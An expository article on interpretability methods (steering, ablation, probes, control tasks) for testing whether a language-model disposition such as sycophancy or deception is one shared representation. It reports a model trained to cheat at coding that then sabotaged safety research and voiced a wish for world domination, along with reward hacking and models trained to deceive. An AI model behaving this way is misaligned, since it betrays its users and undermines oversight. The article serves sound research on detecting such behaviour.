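# Testing whether a disposition in a language model is one shared representation or many task-specific ones

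## What it means for a disposition to be one representation

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict text and, for most products, trained further to act as assistants. These assistants show tendencies that recur across different kinds of tasks. Some flatter their users, and some cheat when a test is hard to pass honestly. A disposition is a tendency like these that appears across many situations. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, want to know whether a disposition has a single cause inside a model or a separate cause for each kind of task.

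*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks. The model's reply calls the user brilliant and agrees that the answer is 5. The experiments used only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody has suggested an answer, so ignorance does not explain the mistake. People call both the praise and the agreement with an error sycophancy. A rise in one internal variable, roughly "please this user", may have produced both. Or the model may have separate variables for praise and agreement, and the prompt happened to raise both.

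The reply doesn't show whether praise and agreement come from one internal variable or separate ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that earlier work mostly assumed one answer or the other. Their experiments, in which they changed praise and agreement independently, favour separate variables. The one-variable answer amounts to compression, meaning that the model uses one internal variable for a behaviour in many tasks instead of a separate rule for each task.

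### Activations, directions and ways of changing them

Inside the model, every word or piece of a word corresponds to a long list of numbers, its activations. A list of d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions, and d runs to several thousand in large models. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer ℓ as

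h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the initial encoding of the text. Attn_k is the output of layer k's attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and MLP_k is the output of a small network that transforms the information at each position. Because layers only add to the residual stream, layer 10's contribution is still present at layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it. This makes the residual stream convenient to measure and intervene on.

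A direction is a vector in this space along which researchers think some property varies. They look for directions because single neurons are usually hard to interpret, as one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model encodes more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A feature here is any structure in the activations that corresponds to a concept and affects the behaviour connected with it.

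The simplest way to find a direction is to collect examples in which a behaviour is present and examples in which it is absent, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (mean of h when the behaviour is present) − (mean of h when it is absent)

This is the difference-in-means vector. An alternative is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property. To find out whether the model uses that information, the experimenter has to change the activations and observe the output.

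Steering does this by adding a multiple of a direction while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

A positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative α should weaken it. If the experimenter takes v from task A and applies it in task B, they can express the result as a transfer ratio, which is the effect of A's direction on B divided by the effect of B's own direction on B.

Ablation removes a direction instead. For a vector r of length one,

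h' = h − (h·r)r

The dot product h·r is the amount of h that lies along r, and the formula subtracts that amount. With h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses both steering, which tests whether a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, and ablation, which tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The paper takes a direction found at layer 40 and projects it out at all 80 layers, since a later layer could otherwise reintroduce it, and ablates a random direction for comparison. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies models that give in to a user's pressure, the control was a direction that had already failed validation. If removing that direction had also changed the behaviour, it would have meant that ablation was disturbing the model in some general way.

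All of this assumes that the property lies along a straight line, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is linear, is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples such as the days of the week, which several models arrange in a circle. The weak form, that some features are linear, has plenty of support and is nearly impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature.

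Whether a test finds a single representation can depend on how the experimenter defines the disposition. Researchers trained probes on a small model that had learned the board game Othello. Probes that classified the piece on each square as black or white were only 62–75% accurate, but probes that classified it as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The model did represent the board, but in terms of whose piece was on each square, not its color. An experimenter could miss a disposition in the same way, because the labels "sycophantic" and "honest" may not match the variable that the model represents.

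Finding a direction that steers a behavior does not show that the behavior has no other representation. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. A known direction steers models towards or away from declining a request, but refusal may have other representations in different layers, or ones with a shape that no single vector captures.

### Why the answer matters

Suppose a developer trains a model to stop flattering people about their essays. If one shared representation controls flattery across tasks, the training also reduces flattery in medical advice and code review, and a probe fitted on essays will detect flattery there too. But a batch of careless training data in one subject can also strengthen that representation and increase flattery in subjects the data didn't cover. If each task has its own mechanism instead, both good training and bad data have narrower effects. The developer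 must then find and fix each mechanism separately, and a lack of flattery about essays is no evidence that the model's medical advice is free of it.

Some dispositions spread from one subject to others. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) further trained (fine-tuned) five models on answers that showed an undesirable trait in one subject, then measured the trait in other subjects. For each pair of trained and untrained subjects, the percentages of answers showing the trait fell close to a straight line after a standard rescaling, and the line was largely the same across models. Models became about as sycophantic in untrained subjects as in the trained one, but unsafe advice spread only partly.

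Compression predicts this kind of spread, but so do some rival explanations, because training might strengthen a late stage of processing shared by several quite different causes. The result shows that the question matters in practice, but it doesn't settle whether the disposition is one shared representation or many task-specific ones.

### The persona selection model

The main current argument for why training would produce one variable rather than many rules comes from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by three researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants. The argument starts from pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Much of that text is by or about people, and predicting what a character will say next requires some representation of the character's aims and temper. Marks and colleagues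 call these simulated characters personas. Post-training, the later phase that turns the predictor into a product, then refines one of them, the Assistant.

*The persona selection model* formally describes pre-training as teaching a language model a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. In this account, post-training updates that distribution. Training on an input x and a reply y shifts weight toward hypotheses on which the Assistant would have given y and away from the others. To forecast the side effects of a training example, one therefore asks, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?"

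Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, the shorter summary for general readers, applies this to a case from the company's own work. Training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. This is an instance of emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. On the persona account, a character who cheats at coding is more likely to be subversive or malicious, so training strengthened those traits along with the cheating. The desire for domination did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for the cheating, because cheating on request is weak evidence of a character's other traits.

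Marks and colleagues give two reasons why training should work by reusing personas. The first is that post-training may mostly draw out abilities the model already has. The second is that almost every post-training example is a conversation in which a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly be speaking, so adjusting an existing character fits the data with little change to the network. They expect deep learning to favour this over learning new mechanisms, and compare it to evolution adapting the vertebrate forelimb into wings and flippers.

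They also have evidence from inside models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations into many rarely active features, each with its own direction. Sparse autoencoders trained on a model before post-training usually still work on it afterwards. Some of their features are active on text in which people are sycophantic or secretive, and adding those features to the activations makes the Assistant sycophantic or secretive too.

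This argument goes beyond compression in one respect, because a character ties several dispositions together, as in the cheating example. But it is also weaker in another, since Marks and colleagues expressly do not assert that the Assistant is one coherent persona in every context. Training still leaves a distribution over characters, which the conversation so far narrows further. A model could therefore be a flatterer when it reads poems and a blunt critic when it reviews code, because each manner comes from a different sort of character.

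An experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) supports the idea that context matters in this way. The experimenters gave a model an opening instruction that set up a persona, such as "Competitor", and trained it to respond under that instruction as it would by default, before training in a new behaviour. In all nine conditions, the behaviour spread further than it did without the preliminary step. For reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), a measure of how confined the behaviour was to its training context fell from 34.6 points to 2.0 under the Competitor persona. How far a behaviour spreads can therefore depend on how close the persona used in training is to the default one.

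Marks and colleagues say they do not know how complete their account is, and one of their examples shows why this matters for dispositions. In it, a model has two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users although neither persona is lying. A deception probe fitted on lying characters could easily miss this.

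The way the evidence was gathered may also favour the persona account. Features that a model carries over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features it acquires later. If so, current methods find mostly the former, and the persona account looks better than it should. Marks and colleagues call this a streetlight effect. In one study, features specific to post-trained models made up under 1% of the total, but they included features for dispositions such as refusal and responses to false information. A small share of features could therefore matter a good deal for the behaviours at issue.

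Post-training grew substantially during 2025 and is still growing. Marks and colleagues saw no sign that year that the persona selection account was becoming a worse predictor, but they still think it plausible that it will. Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of how present assistants behave, but less confident that it is the whole explanation or will remain a good one.

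The persona account gives one reason to expect compression and another to expect exceptions. We still need to look inside the model, and to do that we need a list of what we might find.

### Five possible arrangements

At one extreme, a disposition is a single variable shared across tasks. In the case of sycophancy, a model's praise for a bad poem and its agreement with a wrong sum would both depend on this variable, and other differences between the two tasks would not affect how sycophantic the model is.

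A shared core is a looser arrangement, in which several tasks share part of the representation but task-specific parts also affect the behaviour. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that truthfulness is like this. Probes they trained on any one of five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, worked on the other four but did barely better than chance on sycophantic lies. A single probe trained on all the domains together worked on all of them, so there was a shared direction that training on one domain at a time had failed to find. They caution that tasks may share a direction even when probes fail to transfer between them, and that close similarity between two tasks' directions does not rule out task-specific ones.

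Correlated features can look like either of these. They are separate internal variables that tend to be active together, so a measurement of one also picks up the other. If conversations that invite praise usually invite agreement too, a vector computed for praise will contain some agreement. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), probes and related methods share this failure because they examine one concept at a time and attribute to it the contribution of any other concept that accompanies it. They can therefore flag a concept as important even if the model never used it.

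With a shared output route, separate causes produce the same behaviour through the same late stage of processing. For example, a model might have one variable for low confidence in its own answer and another for seeking the user's approval. Each could feed a late stage that makes words like "you're right" more probable. Training that removes one of these causes would leave the other in place.

The remaining possibility is that the mechanisms are fully separate and only the English word is shared. The standard evidence for this is a double dissociation, in which each of two behaviours can be changed without changing the other. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, take the idea from cognitive science, where researchers use it to show that two mental processes are distinct. A double dissociation requires more than additive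 effects. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that steering two concepts at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, and explains that this can happen even when each feature affects several concepts.

Whether a disposition is one representation can vary by model. Baez and colleagues found that agreement with false facts and agreement with opinions were almost unified in Gemma-3-12B but distinct in Llama-3.1-8B.

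Correlations between behaviours across models can't show whether a disposition is one representation. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours relevant to safety, and a single statistical factor accounted for 60% of the variation. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) similarly grouped traits across many versions of three models, and narcissism, claims of superintelligence and a liking for risk fell into one group. But if some developers put more effort into safety training than others, all 37 behaviours will rise and fall together from model to model, even if each has its own mechanism inside each model.

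### A worked example

A numerical example shows what results the tests would give under these arrangements. It uses an activation space with five mutually perpendicular unit vectors, s, a, b, f and g. An experimenter has computed a difference-in-means vector for each of two tasks, A and B. Task B also has a readout, the direction whose dot product with the activations determines how strongly the model shows the behaviour in that task.

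In case 1, the two tasks share a variable s, which is the disposition. Task A's vector is s + a, task B's is s + b, and B's readout is s. The directions a and b are incidental and appear because the examples with the behaviour also differed from those without it in some other way, such as reply length. The vectors have a dot product of 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 1/2. Steering task B with A's vector moves the readout by α, the same as B's own vector, so the transfer ratio is 1. Ablating A's vector subtracts half of s + a from s + b, which leaves ½s − ½a + b and lowers the readout by 50%, from 1 to ½.

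In case 2, f drives the behaviour in task A and g drives it in task B, but the two features tend to occur together. Suppose g is active in 63.4% of the examples that show A's behaviour and in 36.6% of those that do not. The difference, 0.268, becomes the weight on g in A's vector, which is then f + 0.268g. In the same way, B's vector becomes g + 0.268f. The cosine between the two vectors is again 0.5. Because the readout for B is g, A's vector has only 0.268 times the effect on B that B's own vector has. Ablating A's vector removes 13% of B's signal.

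In Case 3, the shared output route, the vectors for A and B are f and g, and their cosine is 0. B's readout is f + g, because the late stage responds to both. A's vector therefore moves B's behaviour as much as B's own vector does, and the transfer ratio is 1. Ablating f leaves g intact, so B's behaviour does not change.

The other two arrangements fit the same scheme. A shared core has the same vectors as Case 1, but its readout is s + b, which includes the task-specific part. Fully separate mechanisms have the vectors f and g and a readout of g alone. The last column of the table gives the cosine between the vectors when they are recomputed on data where f and g vary independently.

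| Arrangement | Vectors for A and B | B's readout | Cosine | Transfer ratio, A to B | B's signal lost when A's vector is ablated | Cosine on independent data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: shared variable | s + a, s + b | s | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Case 2: correlated features | f + 0.268g, g + 0.268f | g | 0.5 | 0.27 | 13% | 0 |
| Case 3: shared output route | f, g | f + g | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
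| Shared core | s + a, s + b | s + b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.5 |
| Fully separate | f, g | g | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Each row of the table has a different combination of results, but no single column identifies the arrangement. A cosine of 0.5 appears in three rows. Perfect transfer also occurs when two unrelated causes meet at the output, even though it looks like the best possible evidence for one shared variable. An ablation can do no harm both when the mechanisms are fully separate and when there is a shared route.

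In a purely linear model, the ablation column adds no information beyond the cosine and the transfer ratio. When two vectors have the same length, as in every row here, the share of B's signal lost is exactly the product of those two numbers. Real networks are not linear, and their later layers can make up for a missing component, so the measured loss may differ from that product. Ablating a real network is informative because it measures this difference.

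A shared core can produce the same three figures as correlated features. If s supplies 27% of B's readout and b the remaining 73%, the cosine is again 0.5, the transfer ratio 0.27 and the ablation loss 13%. On new data where f and g vary independently, shown in the last column, the cosine falls to 0 for the correlated features but stays at 0.5 for the shared core. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter has to find or construct examples in which one feature is present without the other.

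## Choosing tasks and contrasts that keep other features apart

To test for a shared representation, the experimenter picks tasks and, for each one, collects examples that show the disposition and examples that do not. Transfer between two tasks is informative only if they have little in common apart from the disposition. Within a task, the two sets of examples should differ only in whether they show the disposition, because a difference-in-means vector or a probe picks up any other difference just as readily.

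Changing the subject matter is the easiest way to get a second task, but it may change very little inside the model. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (*One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, 2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. In each training pair, the model read the same factual statement under two system prompts (opening instructions), one asking for honesty and one for deception. The wording of those prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in how well the probes worked, while the kind of facts explained 2.5%. Transfer from geography to chemistry is therefore weak evidence of a shared representation. Natarajan and colleagues also wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies. Tasks that use different types differ in what the deceiver is trying to do, so transfer between them is stronger evidence.

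### Perfect transfer with one template

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) reports a lie detector that transferred perfectly between subjects. Nyoma tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on twelve facts each from geography, science and history. Short, direct questions were used to get honest answers, and a role-play prompt that began by proposing a "fiction game" was used to get lies. Nyoma then trained a probe on one subject and tested whether it could separate lies from honest answers in the other two.

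The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Chance is 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest answers higher than lies. All six transfers between subjects scored 1.0. But Nyoma acknowledges that a probe that only detected the role-play prompt would also have scored 1.0.

Nyoma then added a second format, a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one format and tested on the other averaged 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families. Nyoma concludes that the signal is not an artifact of the template. The new test rules out the simplest version of that explanation, but prompt length remains a problem. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the length of the lie prompts, transfer between the Qwen and SmolLM2 models stayed at 0.87–0.90,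 but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The cause of this drop is unclear because the padding disturbed Phi-3 unusually strongly.

A more direct check would use role-play prompts that call for a true answer. According to Natarajan and colleagues, earlier deception probes often flagged harmless fiction and role-play, as a template detector would.

### Control tasks

The worry that a probe can succeed for the wrong reason goes back to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang studied probes that read parts of speech from the language model ELMo. They compared this with a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on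 the control task.

A linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% on parts of speech but also 92.8% on the random tags, so its high accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but their selectivity was more than five points lower.

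*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its prompt-based method scored 74.48% on a random-label control, although other tests had suggested that the method was highly selective. The activations identify the word, so they also contain the information a probe needs to look up the word's random tag.

A difference-in-means vector has little capacity to memorise, but it still needs a random-label control. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) took published directions meant to show whether a model recognises that someone is testing it, and rebuilt them with randomly permuted labels but otherwise the same procedure. The rebuilt directions reached 70–116% of the published scores, partly because researchers in this area report the best layer, and the maximum over dozens of layers is high even for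 a direction that carries no information.

Control tasks do not detect correlated features, though. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a short proof. Let T be 1 when the target property is present and 0 otherwise, and define N the same way for an unwanted property. The score T + ½N is at least 1 when the target is present and at most ½ when it is absent, so its AUROC is perfect even though it changes with N. To find out whether a probe also responds to an unwanted property, the experimenter has to change the examples.

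### Contaminants and their controls

Researchers usually control for topic by building matched pairs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair share a task, are similar in style and length, and differ only in wording that suggests a test or ordinary use. A further check is to hold out a whole topic. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) fitted truth directions on all but one of their topics and tested them on the one left out.

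The prompt template is harder to control because every prompt needs some wording. Noël wrapped identical task text in 36 combinations of phrasings. Within the same combination, directions computed on separate halves of the items had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different combinations had an average cosine of only 0.37, so more items in one wording would not have helped. Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs about nine wordings, with a separate score reported for each.

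Training examples need to vary in tone so that a probe can separate tone from the disposition. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained deception probes on several writing styles and obtained a mean AUROC of 0.979–0.983 on styles absent from the training data.

An experimenter can control for length by selecting examples so that the two length distributions match. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) started with benchmark questions with a median length of 248 characters and user requests with a median of 113, then divided the benchmark lengths into 30 bins and drew equal numbers from each. This avoids padding, which caused problems in the Rift study. A classifier that sees only the text can then reveal any remaining differences. On the 400 prompts that Noël examined, length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595, but simple word counts gave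 0.993.

A model that doesn't know the right answer may also look sycophantic, because it can reasonably defer to the user. *It's Not Always Sycophancy (2026)* keeps only the questions on which a model is completely certain before the user objects, and finds that measures without this filter consistently overestimate sycophancy. Nyoma applied a similar filter to lying, keeping only the 18 of 30 facts that the model stated correctly when asked plainly and lied about in the role-play.

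Finally, grading can produce a spurious result. *Are You Sure You're Sure? (2026)* raises the concern that automated judges usually score sycophancy without having been checked against human judgments. The scoring rule also matters. Nyoma tried to make a model lie by steering it, and counted 8 successes out of 8 when an answer only had to omit the correct word. Most of these answers were incoherent, and the count fell to 0 out of 8 when success required a specific, plausible falsehood. To check graders, Klein had two judge models compare unlabeled original and edited texts in random order, and planted errors to test whether the judges would detect them.

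### Varying two features independently

Matching works for features that the experimenter can hold constant. When another feature may itself be part of the behaviour, it is better to vary both. Take praise and agreement. A two-by-two design has examples with both, with praise only, with agreement only and with neither. Writing μ for the average activation in each cell, the two directions are

v_praise = ½[(μ_both − μ_agreement) + (μ_praise − μ_neither)]

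v_agreement = ½[(μ_both − μ_praise) + (μ_agreement − μ_neither)]

Every subtraction for praise compares examples with the same amount of agreement, so agreement cancels out no matter how often praise and agreement occur together in ordinary conversation. Matching the examples this way produces the last column of the worked example's table, where the formulas give f and g for correlated features but still give s + a and s + b for a shared variable.

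This calculation assumes that the effects add. If praise alone raises s to its maximum, and agreement alone does too, the directions become ½s + a and ½s + b, with a cosine of 0.2. The experimenter can detect this by computing the interaction, μ_both − μ_praise − μ_agreement + μ_neither, which is zero when the effects add and −s in this case.

Devbunova used the design to separate whether a prompt is a test from whether it looks like one. The usual training data contrast benchmark questions with casual user requests, which differ in both context and format. A probe trained on such data from Llama-3.1-8B classified 94.5% of user requests as evaluations after Devbunova rewrote them in a benchmark format. A probe trained on all four combinations of context and format misclassified 7.2% of them. The second probe had the advantage of training on rewritten requests, but its success shows that the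 activations distinguish the two contexts even when the format doesn't.

Klein found the same dependence on training data across many probes. When gender matched the stereotype in 90% of the training biographies of surgeons and nurses, probes on one model had equivalent accuracy, but changing only the gender moved their occupation scores by between 9% and 42% of the gap between the two professions. When gender and occupation were independent in the training data, the systematic shift mostly disappeared.

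A direction can also transfer between tasks because it tracks a feature other than the intended one. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) showed this by crossing whether an answer was correct with whether the model later judged it correct. Across four models, Lu fitted directions on mathematics and tested them on film questions, and the reverse. The self-judgement direction transferred every time, with AUROCs of 0.572–0.928, while the correctness direction always scored below chance, at 0.167–0.441. An ordinary contrast between correct and incorrect answers also transferred, but it ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. An experimenter with only that contrast could have reported a shared representation of correctness, although the part that transferred tracked the model's judgement of its own answer. Lu's sample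 included only confident judgements, so it does not show how often such conflicts occur in normal use.

### When two labels coincide completely

If two features are always present or absent together in the training data, no analysis of those data can separate them. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing. In an earlier version of this problem, Bürger and colleagues found that a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes a general component with one that reverses for negated statements. Adding negated statements separates the two.

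In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change at random on every trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the bit. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a truth probe fitted on those trials is also a prescribed-answer probe. On rival trials, the two labels are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

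Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it deceived the rival on every trial. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, while a probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations still encoded the true bit, so the low score doesn't show that training taught the model to hide or discard the truth. Since the prompt states the bit, the mixed probe may have detected a retained copy of the input. The mixed probe also had about 700 training examples, compared with 350 for the ally probe, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

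Fitting a new probe for each condition can also mislead researchers. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of the instruction to deceive rivals. New probes for each variant had AUROCs on rival trials from 0.080 to 1.000, whereas a single probe fitted on a reference instruction stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On one variant, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986, although both were perfect on ally trials. A fixed probe can mislead too. In a version of the game where Gemma had to infer the bit, probes fitted on the original game scored as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000.

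Jayabahu recommends fitting truth probes on both honest and deceptive contexts where labelled examples of deception exist, and reporting results from fixed and refitted probes together. The output symbol should vary independently of its meaning. Deception rates should be split by the true answer, because two of the trained models gave rivals the same answer every time and so appeared to deceive them about half the time. Jayabahu also recommends choosing token positions with the chat template in mind and reporting uncertainty for every score.

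Sycophancy data can have the same problem. If the user is wrong in every sycophantic example, agreeing with the user and stating a falsehood have the same labels, so the data also need cases in which the user is right.

### What to decide before seeing the results

Across Noël's 36 wordings, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 on the same four models. A researcher who chose the wording after seeing these results could have reported that the score rises with model size or that it falls. Researchers should therefore write a plan in advance that lists the tasks, several wordings for each, and which tasks are closely or distantly related.

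The plan should also specify which layers to use. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network's depth. Lu instead averaged over all layers between 40% and 80% of the depth in every model. The behavioural measure needs a strict definition of success and a grader whose judgements have been checked against human ones.

Controls should go through the same procedure as the real direction, including any search for the best layer. Lu used shuffled labels and random directions of matching length as controls. A matched control also keeps any structure that might produce a false success. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers (2026)* shuffles labels only among states at the same position in the model's reasoning, because position alone predicts part of the outcome. For edited texts, Klein replaced neutral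 words with synonyms as a placebo.

The threshold for calling a representation shared should account for uncertainty. Klein treats two probes as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference in AUROC lies within 0.01 of zero. An experimenter could similarly call a variable shared only if the whole interval for the transfer ratio lies above 0.8, call the variables separate only if it lies below 0.2, and leave anything else undecided. These cut-offs are illustrative. A shared output route would also pass the upper one, so the plan also needs a criterion for the cosine on independently varied data.

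## Measuring how similar the representations are across tasks

The experimenter can extract a representation of the disposition from each task and measure how similar these representations are. The simplest measure is the cosine between two task vectors. Other methods compare subspaces, test one task's probe on another task, or compare all of the activations at once. None of these methods shows whether the model uses the information in its activations.

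### Cosines between task vectors

Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine within about 1/√d of zero. Llama's 70-billion-parameter models have 8,192 dimensions, which makes 1/√d 0.011, so nearly any measured cosine looks far above chance. But activations don't vary equally in all dimensions. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively varied in fewer than 100, and random directions within 100 dimensions typically have cosines within about 0.1 of zero. Difference-in-means vectors recomputed with shuffled labels give a more realistic baseline for chance, because they stay within the dimensions where the data vary.

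A cosine of 1 is an unrealistic upper benchmark, because the direction for a single task can change with the wording. Noël's directions for the same items in different wordings had an average cosine of only 0.37. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), truth probes for some factual-recall tasks were almost perpendicular to probes for the same tasks when the prompt asked the model to judge correctness. A cosine of 0.3 between two tasks may therefore be about as high as the cosine between two wordings of one task, so the experimenter needs both numbers to interpret either.

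A direction computed on one task can still work on another when the cosine between the two tasks' directions is low. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) computed directions for correct answers on three tests: science reasoning, biology, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. No pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31 in any of five models. But using the science direction to choose answers on TruthfulQA improved the score by 12.9 percentage points for Gemma, 8.6 for Llama and 4.8 for Qwen.

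### Overlap between subspaces

If a disposition occupies several dimensions, one vector per task captures only part of it. The experimenter can instead represent each task by a subspace of k dimensions and find the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, define the overlap as the average squared cosine of these angles:

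overlap = (cos²θ_1 + … + cos²θ_k) / k

The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. For random subspaces, its expected value is k/d, or 0.00078 for four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space. Measured as an angle, the random baseline is close to 90°, and *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* reports an average of about 88.7° in roughly 4,000 dimensions.

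Different kinds of sharing can give the same average. Two planes have an overlap of 0.5 if they share one line and are otherwise perpendicular (squared cosines of 1 and 0), but also if both principal angles are 45°, in which case they have no direction in common. Reporting each angle separately distinguishes a fully shared direction from general partial similarity.

Sharma and colleagues measured overlap between five kinds of refusal, such as refusals over copyright and over harmful requests. The raw overlaps were high, mainly because every kind of refusal involves the same final choice between complying and refusing. After they removed the two directions most correlated with that choice, the remaining overlaps ranged from low to high. This correction reduces the influence of the final choice, but it could also remove part of a shared disposition. Even the corrected overlap did not reliably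 predict how much removing one category's subspace would affect another category. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that subspaces for writing style overlapped across subjects more than subspaces for persona did, so large overlaps are not specific to dispositions.

### Testing one task's probe on another

Probe transfer more directly tests what matters in practice, which is whether a detector built for one task works on another. Training a probe on the second task shows how well a linear probe can do there, for comparison.

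Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, compared probes across seven question-answering datasets. The probes predicted whether a model's own answer was correct. They transferred between datasets of general factual questions, but mostly failed to transfer between those and biology or mathematics. Most cosines between probes were below 0.5, and pairs with higher cosines tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59). Azizian and colleagues concluded that the representation of truthfulness depends on the task.

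Transfer scores need a stricter baseline than an AUROC of 0.5, such as the scores of random directions. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) had models play deceptive and honest characters and took the difference between the average activations for the two. The resulting direction transferred across six sets of lies and honest answers from Llama-3.3-70B with a mean AUROC of 0.916. It scored 0.912 on a set in which the model denies knowing answers that it does know, but the central 95% of scores from 1,000 random directions reached as high as 0.926 on that set. Nearly all the lies in the set were denials, so a direction that responded only to the words of a denial could do well. When Al Zami and colleagues compared the lies with honest denials that used the identical sentence, the score fell to 0.721, again within the range of random directions. Nyoma's perfect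 transfer within one template raised the same problem.

### Comparing whole representations

Some methods compare all of the activations and don't require a probe. In representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced in neuroscience in 2008, the experimenter measures how different each pair of examples is in each of two representations, then correlates the two sets of differences.

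Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses tables of dot products instead. Let K contain the dot product between every pair of examples in the first representation, and L the same for the second, after centring both tables to remove the effect of the averages. Then

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that CKA is the cosine between the two tables and ranges from 0 to 1. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced CKA for questions such as whether networks with different random starting weights learn similar representations. It suits this because the same examples can go through both networks, and their individual neurons don't have to correspond.

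Comparing two tasks inside one model is harder. The tasks have different prompts, so the experimenter has to pair them, for example by using the same 200 subjects in both. The disposition may also account for very little of the variation in the representations. Suppose the subject contributes a component with variance 100 that is the same in both tasks, and the disposition contributes a component with variance 1 that is unrelated across tasks. The CKA is then 100²/(100² + 1²), or 0.9999, even though the tasks share no representation of the disposition.

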